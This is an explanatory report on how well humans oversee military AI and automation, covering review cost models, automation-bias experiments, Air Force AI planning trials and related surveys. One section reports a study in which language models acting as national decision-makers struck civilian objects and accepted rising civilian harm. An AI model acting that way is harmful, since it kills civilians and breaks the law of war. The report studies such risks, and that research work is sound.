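A daily average can understate how many people are needed at peak times. If half of the 1,000 decisions had to be made during a two-hour attack, 42 people would have to work at once, though most of them would have little to do for the rest of the day.

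An organisation with only five reviewers could give each decision less than two and a half minutes, or check fewer of them. Checking a random tenth would take just over two shifts and miss about nine-tenths of the errors, but it would show how common errors are. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is oversight rather than control. Checking the riskiest tenth could prevent more harm, but only if someone can identify the risky decisions without examining every decision.

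### When checking pays

Even an affordable check may not be worthwhile. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures, by comparing how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm and what those mistakes cost. A similar comparison shows whether adding a human reviewer to a machine is better than using the machine alone. For each decision, checking pays when

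*e·c·H* > (1 − *e*)·*r·M* + *D*.

On the left, *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *H* is the harm an error does. Their product is the harm checking prevents on average. On the right, *r* is the share of correct actions the reviewer rejects, *M* is the harm such a rejection does, and *D* is the harm the delay does.

Suppose a program sends spare parts to army units and gets 5% of its decisions wrong. A wrong shipment costs $1,000. The reviewer wrongly stops 2% of the correct shipments, at $200 each, and takes 10 minutes per decision, which costs $10 in delay and working time. The right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.02 × $200 + $10 = $13.80. The left-hand side is $50 × *c*, so the result depends on how many errors the reviewer catches:

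| Share of errors caught | Average gain or loss per decision |
|---|---|
| 80% | Gain of $26.20 |
| 50% | Gain of $11.20 |
| 20% | Loss of $3.80 |
| 0% | Loss of $13.80 |

The reviewer must catch about 28% of the errors to break even. Someone who approves everything without looking catches none but also rejects no correct shipments, so the only loss is from the delay. The Cipher Brief describes a real example of review with a low *c*. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired Americans as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes.

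Catching more errors isn't always better, because a more suspicious reviewer also rejects more correct actions. If the parts reviewer caught 80% of errors instead of 50%, but wrongly stopped 15% of correct shipments instead of 2%, the gain would fall from $11.20 to $1.50 per decision.

Checking is less worthwhile when the program makes fewer errors. If its error rate fell to 1%, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $10 of harm per decision, at a cost of about $14. But if each error cost $10,000, checking would again be worthwhile as long as the reviewer caught at least 14% of errors. Whether a person should check a system's work can therefore depend on the stakes, which don't affect the system's level on most scales of autonomy.

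The inequality also helps to allocate scarce reviewers. Five people have 2,400 minutes in a shift, so they could check 240 of the 1,000 shipments for 10 minutes each or all of them for 2.4 minutes each. If they catch 80% of errors in the longer checks and 20% in the shorter ones, and wrongly reject the same share in both, the longer checks save about $6,300 a day and the shorter ones about $3,800. If the shorter checks caught only 10% of errors, they would lose $1,200 a day compared with letting the machine work alone.

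For weapons, the harms include deaths, and there is no agreed way to put a number on them. The harm from delay can also far outweigh everything else. In the missile example, waiting 15 seconds for approval raised the chance of the missile getting through by 19 percentage points. Review could still be worthwhile if the radar often mistook airliners for missiles, but not if such mistakes were extremely rare. The inequality can't determine how to weigh the lives of a ship's crew against those of an airliner's passengers, but it shows which error rates people would need to know before they argue about it.

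### What the averages leave out

All four models use averages, and the inputs can change together. The machine and the reviewer may make the same mistakes, for example when both rely on the same blurred image. Suppose half of a machine's errors come from such images, and the reviewer catches 10% of these but 80% of the others. The reviewer then catches 45% of all errors, but an organisation that had tested its reviewers only on clear images would expect 80%.

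Machines have the same problem. Two sensors that each detect 95% of targets will together detect 99.75%, but only if they fail independently. Prengaman and colleagues recommend combining different types of sensor, such as radar and infrared, so that the same interference is less likely to defeat both.

Fatigue can make a check harmful for part of a shift even if it is useful on average. If the parts reviewer's catch rate fell steadily from 80% of errors at the start of an eight-hour shift to 20% at the end, the checks in the last hour would cost more than they saved. Automation bias, which experiments have measured, may also lower *c* when the machine is reliable and errors are rare.

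In war, an enemy can deliberately make the inputs worse. Ousborne noted that missile manufacturers were already advertising that they could make several missiles arrive almost simultaneously, which creates the kind of peak that overloads a crew. Jamming can delay detection or create false tracks. A thousand convincing decoys would double the work of a team that checks a thousand real targets, and an enemy who knows how the team checks targets can design the decoys to take up as much of its time as possible.

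### A simulation of changing autonomy

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a human operator and an AI system planning an attack together. The model tracks six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the person's trust in the AI, the AI's authority to act, and the person's mental workload. The current values of some quantities determine how fast others rise or fall.

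Authority, for example, changes at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared understanding is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35. The last two terms cancel, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18.

The fictional mission is a cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour, but might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping. The simulation scores the attack by weighing the expected military advantage against the harm to civilians. For about 30 minutes, the person and the AI learn from each other, trust grows and the score is slightly positive. Trust then collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the planning period, so Maathuis and Cools conclude that the commander should delay, abandon or replan the attack.

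The 44% follows from the chosen equations and starting values, not from observations of real planners. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so withdrawing authority automatically makes the attack look less worthwhile. That assumption is questionable because shutting down an air-defence network is worth the same to the attacking pilots whether a person or an AI planned it. The model's measure, whether a score stays positive for most of an hour, also differs from the test in the law of war, which is whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

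Some of the equations don't produce the intended behaviour. The mission's policy requires authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with the starting values for trust and shared understanding, the authority equation makes it rise slowly even if uncertainty jumps to 1. The printed workload equation subtracts a term that grows with the share of work the person does by hand, so doing more by hand would reduce their workload. This may be a misprint, and the program may use a different formula.

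Maathuis and Cools regard the model as effective partly because its results fit military doctrine, for example that autonomy should decrease as uncertainty rises. But they wrote that relationship into the equations, so the results can't confirm it. The simulation is more useful for exploring how changes might interact, such as whether better explanations from the AI would keep trust from collapsing. To predict what would happen in a real headquarters, researchers would first have to measure how fast officers' trust, understanding and workload change.

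## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Whether human checking is worthwhile depends largely on how many of a machine's errors the person catches. No formula gives that number, so psychologists estimate it by giving volunteers a machine that usually works and observing what they do when it fails.

### The tasks that automation leaves

Much of this research builds on Bainbridge (1983), which predates most of the experiments. *Ironies of Automation* draws on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operators, who mostly watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

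Earlier studies had shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

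Taking over is also difficult because physical skills fade without use. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the process like a beginner, just when it is behaving unusually. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

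If a computer weighs more information than its operator can, and does it faster, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's studies, and did not test the whole argument in an experiment. One part is hard to test in a laboratory, namely that operators in the early 1980s had often learned their skills before automation and later generations would not have that experience.

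Bainbridge thought that failures developing within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. This is sound advice for a reactor, but a warship's crew doesn't control whether an enemy fires a missile at them.

### Taking over after a failure

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Volunteers did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and had different amounts of control. When the program failed, people who had left more of the task to it were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide. The rank correlation between the level of automation and performance after the failure was about −0.84, where −1 would mean that performance fell with every increase in automation.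 Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been receiving information passively instead of working through it.

This result does not always recur. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people controlled a changing simulated system whose automation failed several times. Routine performance was better with more automation, but the level of automation had almost no consistent relationship with performance after a failure. People also reported a higher workload with more automation.

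In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, then checked whether the results rose or fell with automation.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
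| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tends to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it after a breakdown. The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing machines that only gather or analyse information with machines that also select an action. The correlations there were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people maintain the understanding they need to take over. If so, an officer who approves a target chosen by a program is less prepared for the program's failure than one who chooses a target from a map the program has drawn.

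That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory where two of the meta-analysis's authors worked. The ranking method also leaves out the size of each effect. The volunteers were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning object to predicting performance from levels of automation because complex workplaces differ in kind from simple ones. They argue that researchers should build up knowledge from the workplaces themselves. Their argument is a good reason not to use the correlations to forecast how a particular control room will perform, but a weaker reason to ignore the trade-off when designing one.

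### Following wrong advice

An operator knows to take over when a machine visibly breaks down, but a machine's wrong advice looks the same as its right advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this problem with 56 engineering students who looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and order the right repair.

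One group of 14 students worked without help. The other three had a program that diagnosed each fault. For one group it only gave the diagnosis, for another it also recommended what to do, and for the third it carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. The program diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told the students that the program was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

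Of the 42 students who had a program to help them, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without a program got that fault wrong. The researchers had expected the most automated version to mislead the most students, but it misled five, while the other two versions misled six and seven. The groups were too small to show that the type of help makes no difference.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the program was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. A record that a reviewer opened every file is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer understood what was in them.

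The program still reduced the total number of mistakes. Students without it got about 9% of the 18 ordinary faults wrong, or roughly 1.6 each, while students with it got almost none wrong. Even with the last fault included, students with the program averaged less than half a mistake each. Whether the program is worth using depends on whether the rare errors are more harmful than the common ones.

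People who identify possible enemies have less time and opportunity to investigate. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten aircraft, had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and had to say whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

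How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

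The curve is shallow, and its upper end is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching measures reliance rather than error, since a sensible person should change a wrong answer after good advice. The data are from 2022, and people's background in AI has probably changed a great deal since then.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' answers with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used the easier aircraft, which people could check against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

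Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The estimates adjust for practice results, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also answered three years after the public, when AI tools were much more common.

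The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, and the design would have produced only about 520 easy rounds with AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### People and AI compared with either alone

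The experiments so far mostly compare people who have help with people who don't, and leave out how well the machine would do alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary.

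The combination beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference. But it did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The result depended strongly on which was better:

- If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone.
- If the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the usual arrangement for a human in the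 loop.

These results mostly predate current AI models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted the results. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35.

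The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. But the follow-up and the 2024 analysis cover almost entirely different experiments, so the agreement between them is good evidence that the problem persisted with newer AI.

If AI continues to improve faster than people do, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews than the birds, and letting a person make the final decision in those tasks will on average make the decisions worse. Human review of weapons could still be justified, because the few errors a reviewer catches may be the ones that would have killed civilians. The meta-analyses can't show whether they are.

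Dividing a task between people and AI may be better than having both make the same decision. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. The result does fit the earlier proposal by Parasuraman and colleagues to set a separate level of automation for each function.

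### Remedies and what they cost

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people how confident the machine was in each answer, so that they would know which ones to check, made no significant difference on average. Explanations made no significant difference either, although the 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. A confidence figure can also mislead people when the machine is confidently wrong, and reading it takes a little time in every case.

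Information about how thoroughly a machine has been tested may be more useful to trained people than to the public. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. The public comparison group switched about equally often in both cases. Officers can learn a system's test record before a mission, so this remedy takes no time from the decision. But they can only use the record to judge how far to trust the system in general, not whether its latest answer is wrong.

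Another remedy is to make people reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that make people think critically and verify the output independently. Their experiment can't measure how much answering first helps, because every participant answered before receiving advice.

The time and staff needed for people to judge before seeing the machine's answer are easier to estimate. If a person needs ten seconds to identify an aircraft, the decision takes ten seconds longer, plus any time spent comparing the two answers. The person and the machine could work at the same time, which would shorten the delay but not reduce the number of people needed. For a program that produces thousands of targets, an army could limit independent judgments to a random sample or to the riskiest cases.

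Practice with a machine's failures seems to work better than a warning. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same life-support task in which 21% to 75% of volunteers accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had never experienced a failure, for example in training, tended to check less. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, a failure also changed people's behaviour more than a series of correct diagnoses did.

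Careful supervision takes time, first for training and then for checking advice that is usually right. In the first experiment, students took about 21 seconds to respond to a correct diagnosis with the most automated program and about 28 seconds with the other two. At 28 seconds each, 1,000 diagnoses would take almost eight hours, or one person's whole shift. That is practical in many plants, but even a single 28-second check would be far too slow for the *Gravely*'s gun.

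Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Training on simulators avoids this problem, but simulators can't include faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators need to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular faults. Bainbridge also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

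With adaptive automation, people and machines divide the work differently as conditions change. For example, a program could take over navigation while a pilot deals with a threat, and return it afterwards. This limits the pilot's workload and keeps the pilot in some practice. But each handover takes attention, and a person who gets a task back needs time to find out what has changed. A system that takes over whenever people are busy will act alone most often during an attack, when its mistakes may matter most.

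More automation can give people more time to check. In a 2002 experiment that Manzey and colleagues discuss, some volunteers had to carry out the repairs a program recommended, while for others the program carried out the repairs unless they vetoed them. Those with the veto spent longer checking the diagnoses and did better when they had to return to manual control. However, the veto period was fixed, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the cause uncertain.

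### What laboratories leave out

The volunteers in both experiments had little to lose. The students in the life-support experiment received €70, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might make them panic. Neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

The experiments are also too short to reproduce months of routine. In the life-support experiment, a fault occurred every six or seven minutes, and the aircraft survey gave wrong advice about half the time. An operator of a dependable system might see no serious error all year. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which concluded that people over-rely on automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance on very reliable machines. But professional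 operators know their equipment better than students who have had a day's training.

Volunteers can usually disagree with a machine without having to justify it. An officer may have a superior who wants more targets by noon, or may work under procedures that discourage rejecting the machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault if such procedures lead to overreliance, and suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams. Air Force trials with military planners and records of warehouse workers overriding software during ordinary work come closer to real working conditions.

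### What the public accepts

The laboratory results give little evidence of how much human control people want. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

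| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests ways to attack during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Fully autonomous lethal force was rated lowest everywhere, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attack system would have met more opposition. The columns are also less distinct than their headings make them look, because programs that identify targets and programs that suggest attacks both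 leave the decision to a person.

Support for military AI depended most on whether people thought AI in general was good for society. People more willing to use military force also supported military AI more. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly affected the overall ratings but clearly lowered the rating for fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use slightly more, perhaps because they feared falling behind an enemy that had it.

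These attitudes matter to governments, but the survey measured what people find appropriate, not how often a person in the loop would catch a mistake. Respondents may want a person to approve each attack because they think someone should answer for it, whatever the error rate.

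## Military trials: planning and managing troops

Outside the laboratory, the US Air Force has run trials since 2025 in which military staff plan simulated operations with and without AI. The trials deal with troop management, which means deciding which units do which tasks, in what order they move, what weapons and support they get, and who fills which post.

### The planning steps that AI drafts

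In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Capt. Steven Mohan, an air battle manager who assigns aircraft to targets, explains that a single air attack may need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Finding and matching all of these by hand is slow.

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision and tests software for a few of them. The programs it has tried do three jobs:

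- They suggest what could be done about a target.
- They rank the weapons or other means of doing it.
- They add the support that the best matches need, such as tankers or sensors, to make a complete course of action, a plan that sets out which units do what, where and when.

The trials leave out personnel decisions, such as who should lead a unit, and officers still set the aim and issue the orders. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the intended product is an AI staff officer that drafts reports and plans, not an AI commander.

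### The DASH trials

In a typical trial in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers have about two weeks in Las Vegas to write software for one planning step, while battle managers test and criticise it.

In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff ran a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force told Breaking Defense that with AI the staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, while the AI made errors about as often as people did. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the run with AI came second.

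DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. The programs responded in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department said the software was about as accurate as people.

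The AI's speed advantage depends on how it is measured. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, says that people took about 16 minutes to draft three plans and AI about eight seconds to draft ten. The AI therefore finished about 120 times as fast and produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the advantage was sixteen-fold. These figures measure how quickly recommendations appear, not how soon a commander can safely act on one.

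Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. The program had overlooked the weather; it had not invented a weapon or target, as the headline might suggest. This error is harder to spot than an invented aircraft, because a reviewer has to know the weapon and check the forecast. Ohlund estimated that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

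In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to planning full courses of action, which combine routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to produce theirs, and 48% were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machine's courses of action met the same standard.

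Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under time pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company that reached 97% first converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its program could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

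The 48% therefore mostly measures how people perform on unfamiliar problems with little time. People do face such problems in war, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often experienced planners fail at their usual work. The 97% is the best entrant's score, and a program chosen for its high score will probably do somewhat worse next time.

Weather is another weak point. It caused the problem in Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it, so organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. The high score is therefore not evidence that the programs had stopped proposing infrared weapons under cloud. Ohlund's team did watch for hallucinations and observed none.

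The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and nearly all the published figures come from its own articles or from officers involved in the trials. The figures may well be right, but the Air Force has a stake in them because it wants to develop this software. To check them, outsiders would need the plans, the grading criteria and every team's results. They would also need to know whether the graders could tell which plans came from machines.

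The most useful missing figure for judging human control is the quality of the machine's plans after officers have reviewed them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together usually did worse than AI alone. Officers who get half of their own plans wrong in such a scenario may struggle to spot the 3% of the machine's plans that are bad. They might do much better with the air missions they know.

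### From drafting to choosing

The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 average about 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes for one problem, longer than people took to draft three plans from scratch, and more than eight hours for all 20. Five seconds is also far too short to check whether a weapon's sensor suits the weather.

In practice nobody would read the whole list, because the programs ranked their options according to the commander's intent and an officer could look at just the top ten. This takes ten minutes at one minute per option, six fewer than drafting by hand, but 20 minutes at two minutes per option, which gives the officer a wider choice but takes four minutes longer than drafting. The bottleneck has moved from drafting to choosing, so whether AI speeds up the whole decision depends on how long a careful check takes.

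An officer with many plans to choose from loses little by wrongly rejecting a good one, because he or she can take the next, whereas wrongly stopping a shot at an incoming missile may lose the ship. But if a program doesn't account for the weather, all ten of its best plans may have the same flaw, and rejecting one of them achieves nothing. Programmers can add a rule that blocks infrared weapons in thick cloud, but such rules only catch mistakes that someone has thought of.

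Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that when the uses are narrow, operators have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check the machine's work.

This is sensible, but it conflicts with one of the software's main attractions, which is that it can suggest options an officer would not have considered. A sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, when a satellite might have done it without endangering a crew. He also admitted that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Officers are least able to check the suggestions that add most to their own ideas. An army can have a specialist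 review them, but the review takes up some of the time saved.

Officers' trust in the software can also grow faster than their ability to check it. One lieutenant started DASH 3 sceptical and came to trust the software, although she described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. That is a sensible way to use a draft. But volunteers in the life-support experiments checked less when they had never experienced a failure, and two weeks of mostly good advice could have the same effect on officers.

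### Three programs in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three planning steps in a trial called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how software from different companies passed results from one step to the next, starting with possible actions, then ranked weapons, then full courses of action. One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. This is one team's experience after a week of practice, and the Air Force was still analysing its data when it spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

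Errors can build up along such a chain of programs. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, the figure is 91%. An officer who sees only the finished plan also can't tell whether the first program dropped a better idea, such as jamming a radar instead of bombing it.

The battle managers in MASH had more influence than an officer who only approves plans. They looked for faults in the software's logic and reported them to developers sitting behind them, who quickly changed the programs. This gave the people who would use the tools control over them in advance. That control will be harder to maintain once the software is in a wartime headquarters and its developers are elsewhere.

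A further DASH trial in July 2026 changed the rules of engagement (the orders that specify when troops may use force) while the scenario was running. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or quality. Still, such changes are a good test of human control, because a plan that a commander has already approved may break the new rules.

### Thunderforge and larger plans

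The DASH programs plan for the next few minutes or hours. Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is for planning campaigns, and its tasks include dividing resources across a whole theatre of war (Defense One, 2025). In March 2025, the unit awarded a prototype contract to Scale AI, which is using software from Anduril and Microsoft, and chose the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users (DefenseScoop, 2025).

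Some of Thunderforge's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, review war plans instead of writing them. They work in parallel on different parts of a plan and point out weaknesses that human planners have missed. The Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person checks the machine's work. Planners who write the plan themselves form their own judgment before they see the machine's output, as research on automation bias recommends. But they save less drafting time and may have to deal with many unfounded objections from the machine. Thunderforge is also supposed to draft plans and orders, so its users could lose the advantage of forming their own judgment first.

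The only performance figure comes from the vendor's publicity. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% cut in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that promotes the same brochure, attributes the number to tests by an unnamed defence research organisation, in which teams completed mission analysis 36% faster with results at least as good as those of control groups. The brochure seems to rest on these tests, but mission analysis is only an early part of planning, so they don't support a 36% cut in planning time overall. If the figure is right, a ten-hour analysis would take about six and a half hours. That saving is useful but much smaller than the speed-ups reported from DASH, perhaps because staff do much besides generate options.

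Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that the service would also use the same AI tools to explore both sides' plans in wargames, including the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that simulating commanders' personalities could help represent the confusion of war, which planners don't really know how to model. He also warned that adversaries may think differently and have different guardrails.

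Testing plans against an artificial enemy could expose weaknesses that a busy staff would miss. But if one program drafts the plan and a similar one plays the enemy, both may make the same wrong assumption, for example that the enemy will retreat after heavy losses. The plan would then win every simulated battle because of an assumption that doesn't hold in a real one. Having human players try to beat the plan would be a useful check.

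### Language models and the law of war

A plan can be fast and workable but illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this risk with three general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. The models acted as countries' decision-makers in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world, choosing their actions over several turns.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, at breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use is also a choice about legal and moral risk.

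Newer models have replaced these three, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models in the simulation also made the decisions themselves, while a planning program would pass its suggestions to an officer. The experiment therefore shows which options a program might suggest to a commander, but not which ones the commander would approve or whether officers in the same crises would have chosen better.

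Software can easily remove some illegal options before anyone sees them, such as any plan to attack a hospital on a protected list. A rule for a power station that supplies both an army base and a city is much harder to write, because whether the attack is legal depends on how much it would help and how many people would suffer. The rise in accepted harm also suggests that testing a model on isolated questions is not enough, since its later choices may be worse than its early ones.

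### One person and many robots

Managing troops increasingly includes managing machines. OFFSET, a programme the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran until 2021, tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. A single operator directed more than 100 of them by giving tactics to groups of vehicles, and software worked out what each vehicle should do.

The fan-out formula shows why grouping matters. If an operator had to spend 15 seconds on each of 100 robots, each robot would have to work alone for almost 25 minutes between turns. If the operator instead spent 15 seconds on each of ten groups of ten, each group would have to work alone for only two and a quarter minutes. Grouping lets the operator keep up, but the operator no longer decides what each robot does.

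### Authority over the plan

Air battle managers have no authority to order a cyberattack or an operation in space. Speaking of MASH, Ohlund said their job is to put together options for the general who has that authority. He wants computers to help present "the highest quality menu of decisions". Much then depends on who decides how the software ranks the options.

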